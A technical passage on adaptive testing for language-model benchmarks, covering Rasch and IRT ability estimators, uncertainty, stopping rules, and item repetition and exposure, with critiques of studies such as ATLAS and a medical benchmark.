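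Bechger and Partchev show that, when Rasch items are equally difficult, Warm's estimate can be calculated exactly with a correction that Haldane published in 1956, which adds half a correct answer and half a wrong one. Ten correct answers out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, which gives an estimated ability of 3.04 if the items have difficulty 0. The posterior mode for the same answers is 1.63, so the estimate after a perfect score on ten items depends heavily on the choice of estimator.

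The weight √I is known as the Jeffreys prior, and one can read Warm's estimate as a posterior mode. Warm rejected this reading because the weight depends only on the test, whereas a Bayesian would use different priors for two groups known to differ in ability. In an adaptive test the weight changes with every item, so models that receive different items have different weights.

The estimators give the following results on the six-item bank.

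| Estimator | B right | B right, C wrong | B right, C right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | none | 0.46 | none |
| Posterior mode | 0.49 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Posterior mean | 0.53 | 0.19 | 1.17 |
| Weighted likelihood | 0.73 | 0.57 | 1.62 |

The estimates differ by up to half a unit, but the selection rule would choose the same next item with any estimator that gives an estimate. At this stage, the choice of estimator affects the score more than it affects which items are given.

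Simulations haven't identified a single best estimator. In Warm's simulations of conventional and adaptive tests, weighted likelihood did better than maximum likelihood and the posterior mode on several criteria over a wide range of abilities, but he didn't include the posterior mean. Wang and Vispoel included it in their simulated adaptive tests, summarised in *Adapting cognitive diagnosis computerized adaptive testing item selection rules*, and found it the best of the Bayesian methods. With moderately discriminating items, maximum likelihood had less bias than the posterior mean but a larger standard error and total error. With highly discriminating items, the difference in bias was generally smaller, and the posterior mean had less bias in tests of fewer than 30 items.

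### Why the ordinary likelihood still works

In an adaptive test the first answer helps to determine the second question, so it may seem wrong to multiply the probabilities as if someone had fixed the questions in advance. Mislevy and Chang (1998), in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*, resolve this by writing out the choice of items explicitly:

P(items and answers | θ) = ∏ P(item t | earlier items and answers) × ∏ P(answer t | item t, θ)

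The first product describes the selection rule. The rule uses the recorded answers and the item parameters but not the unknown true ability, so this product is the same for every θ. It can't affect which ability fits best, so the software can drop it, leaving the likelihood of an ordinary fixed test.

In the example, passing B and failing C has a likelihood of 0.440 at ability 0 and 0.409 at ability 1. The maximum-information rule always chooses C after a pass on B. If the software instead drew C at random from the five best items, both likelihoods would be a fifth as large, and their ratio would still be 1.08. The posterior would also stay the same, because the prior doesn't depend on the selection rule.

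The argument fails if answers are missing for reasons that are related to ability and not captured in the record. Suppose an evaluator discards every question on which a model runs out of time, and weak models run out of time more often. The timeouts are then evidence of low ability, and ignoring them makes weak models look better than they are.

### What happens in long tests

*Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* proves that the ability estimate converges in long adaptive tests, under conditions that differ between response models. Under the Rasch model, the estimate converges if the software can always find an item whose difficulty equals the current estimate. Its variance then approaches 4/n after n items, which gives a standard error of about 2/√n, or 0.2 after 100 items. This is as precise as if the software had known the true ability from the start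 and matched every item to it.

For the two-parameter model, Chang and Ying require the discriminations to stay between two fixed positive limits. In their example of what can go wrong otherwise, the k-th item has discrimination k³, and the test begins with a long run of wrong answers that leaves the estimate far too low. Each later item is so steep that a tiny upward move in the estimate accounts for a correct answer. These moves shrink so fast that the estimate never gets back to the true ability, even if every later answer is correct. If the discriminations instead fall as 1/k, the total information from an infinitely long test is at most about 0.41, which is too little for the estimate to converge.

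Real items don't behave like either example. A more serious limitation is that the proofs assume an inexhaustible item bank. A benchmark has finitely many items and the test doesn't repeat them, so well-matched items eventually run out. Chang and Ying regard the theory as guidance and say that test designers still need simulations. For the three-parameter model, they had to replace the likelihood equation with a close approximation that has at most one solution.

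The other estimators behave the same way as answers accumulate. Warm proved that weighted likelihood has the same limiting distribution as maximum likelihood, and a fixed prior has less and less influence. With a few thousand answers, some of them wrong, the choice among the four estimators therefore makes little difference.

### Two definitions of uncertainty

Software reports an uncertainty with each ability estimate. *Revisiting reliability and measurement precision* (de la Torre, Sijtsma and Kreitchmann, 2026) explains that the formula depends on the estimator. Maximum likelihood uses 1/√I, where I is the test information. The posterior mode adds the prior's information, which gives 1/√(I + 1) for a standard normal prior. The posterior mean uses the standard deviation of the posterior.

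| Answers | Posterior standard deviation | 1/√(I + 1) at the mode | 1/√I at the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| B right | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.44 |
| B right, C wrong | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| B right, C right | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

The posterior standard deviation measures the spread of plausible abilities, given the answers and the prior. 1/√I approximates how much the maximum likelihood estimate would vary if a model of fixed ability took the test repeatedly. The two figures are far apart after one answer because nearly all the knowledge about ability then comes from the prior, which 1/√I leaves out.

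The likelihood and the posterior soon converge. When the summed information reaches 11.1, 1/√I is 0.30 and the posterior standard deviation is about 0.29. In a session that Bock and Mislevy simulated with items modelled on an American military vocabulary test, the two curves were almost indistinguishable after 20 items. In their larger simulation, the spread of the estimates at each ability was very close to the posterior standard deviation, so they treated the posterior standard deviation as an ordinary standard error.

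However, neither figure includes the bias that the prior adds to a particular model's estimate. With information of 11.1, the posterior mean for a model of ability 2.5 is on average 0.21 too low and varies from test to test with a standard deviation of about 0.28. Together, these give a typical error of about 0.34. The stated uncertainty of 0.29 or 0.30 is therefore too small for this model, though slightly too large for a model of average ability.

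### The choices made for language models

During the test, ATLAS updates the posterior mean, which Li and colleagues chose because it is stable when there are few answers. They use Warm's weighted likelihood to estimate the full-bank ability, against which they judge the short test. Their models range from nearly random to highly capable, with abilities from about −3 to 3, and they wanted estimates that were not influenced by a prior.

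Both choices are reasonable on their own, but together they affect the comparison, because the prior pulls the short-test score towards zero but not the reference score. If a test ends with a standard error of 0.3, a model of ability 2.5 will score about 0.21 below its reference on average, even with perfect item parameters. At a standard error of 0.1, the gap is only about 0.02. Part of the measured difference between the short test and the full bank therefore comes from the change of estimator and would remain however well the software chose the items.

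ATLAS also uses 1/√I, instead of the posterior standard deviation, as the standard error of the posterior mean. This makes its tests slightly longer. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 requires information of 11.1 with 1/√I, but only about 10.1 with the posterior standard deviation. One well-matched item with a discrimination of 2 provides the difference.

Hofmann and colleagues use the posterior mode in Fluid Benchmarking, their adaptive test for models still in training. Early versions of a model may fail nearly every item, so the estimate must stay finite, especially in the shortest tests, which have ten items. The mode is harder to justify when the posterior is skewed, as it is after an unbroken run of failures, and Bock and Mislevy considered the mean more stable early in a test.

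Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the posterior mean to estimate ability on both the short test and the full bank. They tested 38 language models on 2,815 medical questions calibrated on more than 40,000 Chinese students, so their standard normal prior pulls every model's score towards that of the average student. This shrinks a short-test score by roughly 9% at a stated error of 0.3 but hardly affects a score based on 2,815 answers. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.988, but this doesn't rule out such shrinkage, because multiplying every short-test score by 0.91 would leave the correlation unchanged.

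An evaluator can report a different ability estimate from the one used to select items. The Psychometrics Centre treats the final estimate as a separate step from the provisional ones, so the software could choose items with the posterior mean and then calculate the published score by weighted likelihood. For a model well outside the calibration group's range, this would remove most of the prior's influence on the score without asking more questions.

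## Deciding when to stop

An adaptive test can continue until its bank runs out of items. Each answer takes time and money, and later answers usually add less precision to the score than earlier ones. The stopping rule largely determines the evaluation's cost and the score's standard error (SE).

### The shortest possible test

Under the two-parameter model, n items with discrimination a have a combined information of at most na²/4, so

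SE ≥ 2 / (a√n)

which gives a minimum length of

n ≥ 4 / (a² SE²)

With a = 1, the formula gives 45 items (rounded up) for an SE of 0.3, as in the earlier example, and 400 for an SE of 0.1. With a = 2, an SE of 0.1 takes 100 items. No selection rule can reach these SEs with fewer items, because the formula assumes that every item, including the first, matches the model's ability perfectly.

For items with a = 1, counting a standard normal prior reduces the minimum test length by only four items, whether the target standard error is 0.3 or 0.1. A guessing parameter of 0.25 has a much larger effect, raising the minimum lengths to 72 and 646 items respectively.

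### Fixed lengths and target errors

The simplest stopping rule is to give every model the same number of items. The evaluator then knows the length of the test in advance, but the precision of the estimate depends on the model's ability. With a bank of Rasch items that all have difficulty 0, the SE after 50 items is 0.28 for a model of ability 0 and 0.67 for a model of ability 3, which answers nearly every item correctly.

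A target SE gives all models about the same precision, but test length varies. In the same bank, reaching an SE of 0.3 takes 45 items at ability 0 and 246 at ability 3. *LASSO-Based Pattern Recognition for Replenished Items With Graded Responses* warns that this rule alone can produce very long tests for a few people of very high or low ability, so its simulations stopped at an SE of 0.3 or after 100 items. A model that reaches an item limit like this may have missed the target SE, so its score should appear with the SE it reached.

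A minimum test length guards against stopping too soon. Three perfectly matched items with a = 4 would bring the reported SE down to 0.29. But three right-or-wrong answers have only eight possible outcomes, and the software calculates the information at an estimate that may still be far from the true ability.

### When further items add little

Some tests can't reach their target SE because the bank has run out of suitable items. One remedy is the minimum-information rule, which ends the test when no unused item offers more than a set amount of information at the current estimate. *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Schizotypal Personality Disorder* lists this rule alongside the target SE. Suppose a model has answered B, C and D from the six-item bank used earlier, and its estimate is 0.53. The most informative remaining item, F, offers 0.19, so a minimum of 0.2 would end the test.

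The software can also calculate how much more information the test needs to reach the target SE. A test with an SE of 0.4 has an information value of 6.25 and needs another 4.9 to reach an SE of 0.3. If the best unused item would add only 0.05, the model would have to answer at least 98 more questions, and the evaluator may prefer to stop and report the SE of 0.4.

Other rules stop when new answers no longer change the result much. Watching the ability estimate itself is risky, because it hardly moves when a model gives an answer that was almost certain, and this can happen while the estimate is still imprecise. Watching the SE is safer, but the threshold needs care. An item with information i lowers the SE by about

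i × SE³ / 2

so the reductions shrink quickly. With perfectly matched items of a = 1, the reduction first drops below 0.01 at the 23rd item, when the SE is still 0.42. A threshold of 0.01 would end this test long before it reached 0.3.

Luijten, Schalet and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing patient burden of PROMs in healthcare through advanced computerized adaptive testing*, tested this rule by replaying more than 3,000 sets of answers to each of two adaptive questionnaires for children, one on anxiety and one on depressive symptoms. The original tests asked four to 12 questions and aimed for an SE of 0.32. Adding the rule, which stopped the test when the SE fell by less than 0.01, cut the average from 10.0 to 7.8 questions for anxiety and from 8.1 to 5.5 for depressive symptoms.

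The new rule saved the most questions for children who reported no symptoms, because the questionnaires have few questions that distinguish between healthy people. These children had been answering all 12 questions without reaching the target, and the new rule stopped them after seven or five. However, their scores also changed by more than 0.3 units of θ. A similar trade-off applies to a language model that passes every hard item in its bank. Stopping early skips questions that would add little, but it also lowers the model's score, because a posterior mean based on fewer passes stays closer to the average.

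Tests in practical use often combine several stopping rules. *EuleApp©* describes a test of early literacy with 177 items. The test stops once the SE reaches 0.387 within the first 49 items, or 0.447 from the 50th. After the 60th item, it also stops if the SE has barely changed over the last ten items, so a single uninformative item can't end the test.

### From standard error to reliability

Test designers often choose the target SE by way of reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. The usual conversion is

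reliability = 1 − SE²

A target of 0.316 therefore corresponds to a reliability of 0.90, and 0.447 to 0.80. The formula is correct only if abilities have a variance of 1, because it uses SE² as the error's share of the total variance. *Electronic Quality of Life Assessment Using Computer-Adaptive Testing* states this condition. For a group whose abilities have standard deviation σ, the formula becomes 1 − SE²/σ².

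The same SE can therefore correspond to different reliabilities. An SE of 0.316 gives a reliability of 0.975 in a group with a standard deviation of 2, but only 0.60 in a group with a standard deviation of 0.5. If an evaluator compares ten leading models of similar ability, stopping each test at an SE of 0.316 doesn't give a reliability of 0.90 within that group.

### The medical study

Zheng and colleagues compared 12 stopping rules in simulations before testing any language models. Seven rules ended the test after a fixed number of questions, and five ended it when the standard error reached a target, ranging from 0.5 down to 0.224. They simulated 3,600 test-takers, 100 at each of 36 abilities from −3.5 to 3.5, and gave each one the test under all 12 rules, using their bank of 2,815 medical questions. They ran each rule with both maximum-information and random question selection.

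The adaptive test needed 58 items on average to reach a standard error of 0.316, while the random test needed 89. At a fixed length of 50 items, the root-mean-square error was 0.40 with adaptive selection and 0.51 with random selection, compared with 0.10 for the full bank. Saving a third of the items is modest for an adaptive test, probably because the software had no well-matched items for people with abilities near 3 or −3. The bank's difficulties run only from −1.11 to 1.44, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

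The loosest rule, which stopped tests at an SE of 0.5, had a root-mean-square error of 0.72, much larger than its target suggests. Much of the excess comes from the prior. At an SE of 0.5, the answers provide information of about 3, so the posterior mean keeps only about three quarters of a person's distance from the average. The simulation had as many people at 3.5 as near 0, so this shrinkage affected many of them strongly. Combining the bias with the random error gives about 0.68, close to the reported figure. The scores still correlated at 0.96 with true ability, since shrinkage hardly affects correlations.

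Zheng and colleagues judged the 0.316 rule the best compromise and used it for the 38 language models, though the preprint's abstract gives the target as 0.3. In the published version, they report that the adaptive tests averaged 37 items, or 1.3% of the bank, and cut the average running time from 6.85 hours to 8.4 minutes. The reported fall in cost from about $1,475 to under $5 per model is a projection for a different benchmark of 59,254 questions.

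The shortest tests had 23 items and were for models whose abilities, estimated from the full bank, were between 0.10 and 0.25. The longest had 73 items and was for OpenAI's o1, whose ability of 2.25 was well above the difficulty of the hardest item. o1 passed 90% of its adaptive items, but would have passed only about half if the bank had contained enough hard questions. The average test was shorter than in the simulation because few of the models had such extreme abilities.

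### How closely the medical scores agreed

The adaptive and full-bank abilities had a correlation of 0.988 and a root-mean-square difference of 0.15. Zheng and colleagues also report that the two rankings agreed perfectly. These results are better than the stated SE implies. The 38 full-bank abilities have a standard deviation of 0.78, so errors of about 0.3 should have produced a correlation of about 0.93. With that standard deviation, the reliability for this group at an SE of 0.316 would be about 0.83, not 0.90.

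The perfect ranking is even harder to explain. In the results table, ten separate pairs of neighbouring models have full-bank abilities that differ by 0.01 or less, such as o1 at 2.25 and gemini-pro at 2.24. Even with a typical error of 0.15, a test would put such a pair in the right order only slightly more than half the time. The adaptive scores tie one of the ten pairs and put the other nine in the right order, which would happen about once in 400 trials if the errors were independent and of this size. The clear gaps between groups of models, which Zheng and colleagues point to, can't explain the order within each group.

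Some scores also look inconsistent. MiniMax-M1 passed 75% of its 48 adaptive items and received an ability estimate of 1.83, while o1-mini passed 88% of its 42 items and received only 1.43. Both scores can be right only if MiniMax-M1's items were about one unit harder on average, but the item difficulties in the bank have a standard deviation of just 0.20. Sorting the adaptive scores separately from the model names could produce both this kind of mismatch and a perfect ranking, but the table isn't enough to tell whether that happened. Until someone checks the answers to individual items, the study is better evidence of how few items the stopping rule needs than of how accurate the resulting scores are.

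Zheng and colleagues compared the adaptive scores with scores from random tests of the same length, averaged over 100 tests per model. The averages were too low by 0.130, compared with 0.033 for the adaptive scores, and placed o1 third. Averaging removes most of the random error, so the remaining error comes mainly from the prior, which has a stronger effect when the items carry less information.

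As a further check, 34 of the models answered 141 open-ended medical questions. Two language models graded the answers, and the grades correlated at about 0.83 with the adaptive scores. This suggests that the test measures more than skill at multiple choice, although a correlation across such a wide range of models is weak evidence that the test can separate models of similar ability.

### Three targets in ATLAS

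Li and colleagues ran ATLAS with target standard errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using at least 30 and at most 500 items per test. They measured the mean absolute error (MAE) of the scores against ability estimated from the full item bank. The benchmarks cover commonsense reasoning (WinoGrande and HellaSwag), common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and science (ARC).

| Benchmark | Items, SE 0.1 | MAE | Items, SE 0.2 | MAE | Items, SE 0.3 | MAE |
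|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 37 | 0.166 | 32 | 0.179 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 30 | 0.073 | 30 | 0.071 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 30 | 0.163 | 30 | 0.165 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 36 | 0.177 | 31 | 0.173 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 35 | 0.120 | 30 | 0.117 |

The minimum keeps a few lucky guesses or very informative early items from ending a test too soon. Li and colleagues also intended it to keep scores stable for very weak and very strong models. But because of the minimum, the two looser targets had almost no effect on some benchmarks. On HellaSwag, tests averaged 30 items under either target, because the models had generally met it by the time the software was allowed to stop.

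The stated precision of those 30-item tests was also much higher than their targets. Reaching an SE of 0.1 in 41 items requires an average information of about 2.4 per item. If the items were equally informative, the first 30 would have brought the SE down to about 0.12. By the formula for the shortest possible test, such items need a typical discrimination of at least 3.1, so the stated precision depends on very high discrimination values, which the calibration may have overestimated.

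### Stated error and measured error

If the SE captured all the error and the errors were normally distributed, the MAE would be √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the SE. An SE of 0.1 would then give an MAE of about 0.08. The MAE is close to this or lower on TruthfulQA and ARC, but nearly twice as large on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K.

The ability estimated from the full bank also has some random error, but too little to explain the difference. Even if the short test and the full bank used entirely separate answers, and each had an SE of 0.1, their scores would differ by only 0.11 on average. They should agree more closely than that, because the full bank includes the short test's items and the two estimates therefore share some of their errors.

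Part of the error arises because ATLAS uses different estimators for the short test and the reference. When Li and colleagues used posterior means for both, the MAEs on HellaSwag fell to 0.087, 0.099 and 0.093 for the three targets, so the result at an SE of 0.1 was close to 0.08. At the same target, the MAE fell only from 0.155 to 0.136 on WinoGrande and from 0.150 to 0.138 on GSM8K, and it rose slightly on TruthfulQA and ARC.

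The MAE on HellaSwag can fall by 0.07 only if the two full-bank estimates used as references differ by at least 0.07 on average, although both use answers to 5,600 items. With information of 100 or more, a standard normal prior should move the estimate for a model of ability 2 by no more than 0.02. The full-bank abilities of at least some models must therefore be less certain than one would expect from 5,600 answers. The remaining error on WinoGrande and GSM8K may come from errors in the item parameters, which the stated SE leaves out.

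The targets had more effect in a second experiment, which tested each subject of MMLU, a large collection of examination questions, separately. Some of these tests ended after about ten items. In professional law, which has 518 items, tests under the three targets used an average of 27, 11 and 10 items, with MAEs of 0.064, 0.151 and 0.188. The first two errors are close to the 0.08 and 0.16 that their targets imply.

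Smaller subjects had too few items. With a target SE of 0.1, ATLAS gave every model all 77 items in college chemistry. The MAE was still 0.029, and since both scores used the same answers, this difference must come from how the software calculated them. In several other subjects, the tests averaged exactly 100 items, apparently because of a maximum length, so many of those scores may not have reached an SE of 0.1.

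### Matching the target to a leaderboard

A target such as 0.3 is a convention and may have little to do with the differences an evaluator wants to detect. Hofmann and colleagues instead ended a test when its SE fell below the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models.

They demonstrated the rule on HellaSwag with saved versions of OLMo1-7B, a model with a public training record. The test needed about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway through. A fixed length of 50 would have used more items than necessary on the early versions and measured some of the later ones less precisely than intended. Their main comparisons nevertheless used fixed lengths, from ten to 500 items.

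A test that meets this target can still rank models in the wrong order. If two models are exactly one average gap apart and each has an SE equal to that gap, this happens about 24% of the time. The target also depends on how crowded the leaderboard is. If twice as many models cover the same range of ability, the average gap halves and a test needs four times as much information. Evaluators who mainly want a ranking can instead stop testing once they are confident enough in each pairwise comparison.

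### Checking after every answer

Repeatedly checking whether to stop can make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose an evaluator passes a model as soon as the 95% interval for its ability lies above a threshold. Every check gives a borderline model another chance to pass by luck, so the risk of a false pass is higher than with a single check at the end.

A target SE is less vulnerable, because it doesn't reward high or low scores. But the software calculates the SE at the estimated ability, so a test is more likely to end when an error has moved the estimate into a range where its items look informative. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, concludes that reliable early stopping requires a valid sequential rule, one that accounts for the repeated checks. The survey adds that sequential methods may save little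 when models are close, since separating them can take almost the full benchmark.

*On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) shows mathematically that the usual confidence intervals are valid for maximum likelihood estimates in sufficiently long adaptive tests, under several selection rules. Extending this result to tests of variable length requires a further argument. The result also doesn't establish that a posterior mean from 30 or 40 items has the error that the software reports.

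### Stopping without a calibrated bank

New benchmarks often have no item parameters, because too few models have answered them. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a package from the UK AI Security Institute that can end an evaluation early without these parameters. For right-or-wrong answers, it estimates the model's average success rate instead of its ability. It is meant for evaluations that repeat each question several times because the model's answers vary.

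The package gives each item its own success rate and pools evidence across items with a hierarchical Bayesian model. After each batch of answers, it recalculates the 97% credible interval, the range that has a 97% probability, under the model, of containing the average success rate. Testing ends when this interval is narrower than a chosen width. A second threshold can end repetitions of a single question sooner. If the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped narrowing, a fallback rule ends the test.

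Very low success rates need more caution, because a model that has failed every attempt may still succeed occasionally. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the package multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In safety evaluations, even one success at a dangerous task can be important.

Pilditch tried the method in nine settings that combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each full run had about 200 items with ten attempts at each, and the target width was 0.05. The package would have cut the number of attempts by between 57% and 97%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened runs differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. The reduction depends heavily on the ten attempts per item, and would be much smaller in an evaluation with only one attempt at each.

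The fallback rule may account for some of these savings. In one setting, GPT-4o answered about half of a set of difficult science questions correctly, and the package stopped after roughly 810 of 1,980 attempts. Even if those attempts had been independent, a 97% interval would have been about 0.08 wide. The package therefore probably stopped because the interval had almost stopped narrowing, while it was still wider than the target of 0.05.

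Bayesian methods have an advantage when a test's length depends on its results, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the answers collected, not on the stopping rule. The intervals can still contain the true value less often than they should. In Pilditch's simulations of right-or-wrong answers, nominal 94% intervals contained it only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to limited data and stresses that the stopping target controls an interval's width, not its accuracy.

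The method also assumes that items within a group are interchangeable and arrive in random order. Choosing items by their information can violate both conditions, so an evaluator can't simply add this stopping rule to an adaptive test such as ATLAS.

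## Why items are not repeated, within a test and across tests

An adaptive test normally chooses only from items that the model hasn't yet answered. ATLAS, Fluid Benchmarking and the medical test work this way, as does the adaptive method in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of a deployed AI agent that changes over time. Designers have to add this rule themselves, because the information formula doesn't depend on which items the model has already answered.

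### Repeats under the maximum-information rule

In the six-item bank used earlier, a model that passes B and fails C has a posterior mean of 0.19. At that estimate, B and C each have information of 0.55, while D, the best unused item, has 0.35. If used items were not excluded, the software would select B or C again.

If the model always answers an item the same way, the test alternates between B and C and never reaches a third item. Passing B raises the estimate and makes C more informative, while failing C lowers the estimate and makes B more informative. The estimate stays close to 0.19, and the stated standard error (SE) reaches 0.3 after about 20 questions, even though the evaluator still knows only how the model does on two items.

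### One answer counted ten times

Counting the same answer more than once can greatly overstate the evidence for one ability over another. Suppose a model passes item B and the software counts that answer ten times. The likelihood at each ability is then the probability of passing B raised to the tenth power. An ability of 2 fits the evidence 1.9 times as well as an ability of 0 when the answer is counted once, but 630 times as well when it is counted ten times.

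| Evidence | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | 1/√I at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| B right, counted once | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.44 |
| B right, counted ten times | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The second row would be correct if the model had passed ten different items with the same parameters as B. If the model has only repeated one answer, the evaluator knows no more than the first row shows. The true ability then typically lies about 1.37 units from the estimate of 1.60, more than twice the stated uncertainty of 0.60.

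Counting a failure on B ten times gives an estimate of −1.60. Two models of equal ability could therefore receive estimates 3.2 units apart because one happened to answer a single question correctly and the other did not.

### When answers vary between runs

If a model picks its words partly at random, repeating a question provides new information because it measures the model's success rate on that item. The value of this information for estimating ability depends on how much success rates vary among items with the same parameters.

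Take a set of items on which a model has a 50% chance of success. If it passes each of them half the time, ten runs of one item are as informative as one run of each of ten items. If it always passes half of them and always fails the other half, ten runs of one item are worth no more than one. In general, R runs of an item are worth

R / [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

separate items, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same item.

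Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this correlation by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. They used a temperature of 0.3, a fairly low setting for how randomly a model picks its words. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The median correlation was 0.74, so five runs of one problem gave about as much information as single runs of 1.26 problems, and even unlimited runs would give only as much as 1.34. Treating all the runs as independent made the confidence intervals for performance on new problems about half as wide as they should have been.

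Part of this correlation arises because problems differ in difficulty, which a response model already accounts for. Repeats would therefore be somewhat more informative in an adaptive test than these figures imply.

A model at temperature zero always picks the most probable next word, but its answers still aren't fully repeatable. *PromptResponse* (2026) summarises a study in which Atil and colleagues tested five models on eight tasks under settings meant to remove all randomness. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared different processors and batch sizes, and found that small computational differences change the probabilities a model assigns to words. The effect is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

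*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in several languages, likewise attributes the variation that remains at temperature zero to the few items on which a model finds two options almost equally likely. Reasoning models vary more because an early difference can grow over a long chain of thought, and some of them don't accept a temperature of zero.

Scoring also adds variation. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that, at temperature zero, results for models accessed over the internet typically changed between runs on 2.8% of items when a stable classifier graded the answers. The figure was 25% when an answer passed if its similarity score was above a threshold, because a small change in wording could move the score across it.

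An adaptive test may be more sensitive to all this than a full benchmark, because it selects items that a model has about an even chance of passing. A changed answer also changes which items come next. Ling and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a complete log of each model's path through the test, because nobody can reproduce the result without it.

### Repeated runs or new items

For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per problem that gives the most precise score:

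R* = √[(μ / σ²) × (cost of a new problem / cost of a run)]

Here μ is the average variance between runs of the same problem, and σ² is the variance in success rates between problems. On their benchmark, repeating problems becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem are best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much. Writing and checking a new programming problem can easily cost that much.

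In an adaptive test the calibrated bank already exists, so running an unused item uses about the same resources as repeating one. With a correlation of 0.74 between runs, a second run adds only about 15% as much information as a new, equally suitable item. One run per item is therefore better while the bank still has reasonably well-matched items. Repeats could be more useful at higher temperatures, or on items that a model passes about half the time, where answers vary most. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot of two or three runs to measure the variation before deciding.

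An evaluator who repeats items also has to score them correctly. Taking a majority vote over five runs, for example, raises a 70% chance of success to 84%. If the calibration used single answers, the item parameters no longer fit and the estimate of the model's ability is too high. A safer approach is to combine the runs of each item before combining items, as Pilditch's package does.

### Near-duplicates

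A mathematics problem with new names and numbers is formally a different item, but a model that can solve the original will probably solve the copy. Counting both as separate evidence is a milder form of counting one answer twice. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026), which is about large examinations for people, warns that items with very similar content can have correlated errors that the response model doesn't explain.

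Li and colleagues found such dependence in about 1% of item pairs on HellaSwag and suggest shared templates or topics as the cause. A test of 41 items contains 820 pairs, so even a random selection would include about eight dependent ones. The maximum-information rule may well select more. Near-duplicates tend to have similar difficulty and discrimination, so when one is the most informative item, the other is likely to be selected next.

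Test builders can prevent this by grouping related items and excluding the rest of the group once a model has answered one of them. These groups are hard to find because comparing texts identifies copied wording but can miss questions that look different and depend on the same fact.

### When the best items run out

Excluding used items makes later items less informative, because the best-matched ones have already been given. Suppose a bank has 100 Rasch items with difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3. For a model of ability 0, the 50 best-matched items provide information of 10.6, which gives an SE of 0.31. The other 50 add only 4.5, which lowers the SE to 0.26. If every item were perfectly matched, going from 50 to 100 items would lower the SE from 0.28 to 0.20.

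A model of ability 3 has suitable items on only one side of its ability level. The best 50 items for it give an SE of 0.36 and all 100 give 0.35, so the test can't reach a target of 0.3. Repeating items would bring the stated SE below the target without making the score more accurate.

In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), adaptive tests on the safety benchmark AIR-Bench reached 95% reliability after 31 questions when they drew on a bank of 5,236 items. With a much smaller bank, they didn't reach that level within the question limit.

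An adaptive test becomes a fixed test when every model receives the whole item bank. This happens in ATLAS with the smallest MMLU subjects, such as college chemistry at a target SE of 0.1, where the software affects only the order of the questions.

### Exposure and overlap across tests

The exclusion described so far applies to one test of one model. The next model starts with the full bank again and will often receive some of the same items.

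Test designers measure this in two ways. An item's exposure rate is the share of tested models that received it. Test overlap is the share of items that two randomly chosen tests have in common. If rᵢ is the exposure rate of item i and many models take the test, then

overlap ≈ Σ rᵢ² / Σ rᵢ

The sum of the exposure rates in the denominator equals the average test length. The average exposure rate is therefore the average test length divided by the number of items in the bank, so it does not show how evenly the software uses the items.

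Suppose a bank has 1,000 items and each test uses 30. The average exposure, meaning the share of tests in which an item appears, is 3%. If the software uses all items equally often, the overlap, meaning the average share of items that two tests have in common, is also 3%. If instead ten items go to every model and the other 990 fill the remaining 20 places equally often, the average exposure is still 3%, but the overlap is about 35%.

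On the five main benchmarks, Li and colleagues report overlaps of 11% to 24% and average exposure rates of 4% to 11%, which they take as a sign that ATLAS uses its item banks broadly. The overlap on HellaSwag suggests narrower use. At a target SE of 0.1, tests averaged 41 of 5,600 items, so the overlap would have been 0.7% if all items had been used equally often. The actual overlap was 11.3%, about 15 times as high.

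Li and colleagues report an average exposure of 3.9% for those tests, although their own definition also gives 0.7%. They may have averaged only over items that at least one model received. In that case, the tests used about 1,060 of the bank's 5,600 items. The reported averages do match the definition in small MMLU subjects such as abstract algebra, where the tests probably reached every item.

Some ATLAS items must have very high exposure. Every test begins with the item whose difficulty is closest to zero, so every model receives it. The second item comes from a set of at most ten, the five most informative if the model passes the first item and the five most informative if it fails. The items in this set therefore have an average exposure of at least 10%.

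For this reason *BanditCAT and AutoIRT* (2024), which is about an English test for people, considers the maximum exposure rate. The median exposure rate can mislead as much as the average. In *CodeGENCAT* (2026), an adaptive programming test for students, one version had a median exposure rate of 12.8%, but pairs of students shared an average of about 25% of their five questions.

Overlap also depends on test length and on which models take the test. On the MATH benchmark, Zhuang and colleagues found that different models received more similar items as the tests grew longer. Models of similar ability usually share more items than a randomly chosen pair, so overlap among leading models could be well above the reported average.

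### Spreading use across the bank

To limit repetition, ATLAS draws each item after the first at random from the five most informative. In a bank of thousands, the top five are often almost equally informative, so little precision is lost. The loss is larger in the six-item bank, where the top five items at an ability of 0 average 0.32 in information, compared with 0.56 for the best one. The random draw also doesn't limit how often an item can be used across tests, so an item that ranks in the top five over a wide range of ability will still appear in many of them.

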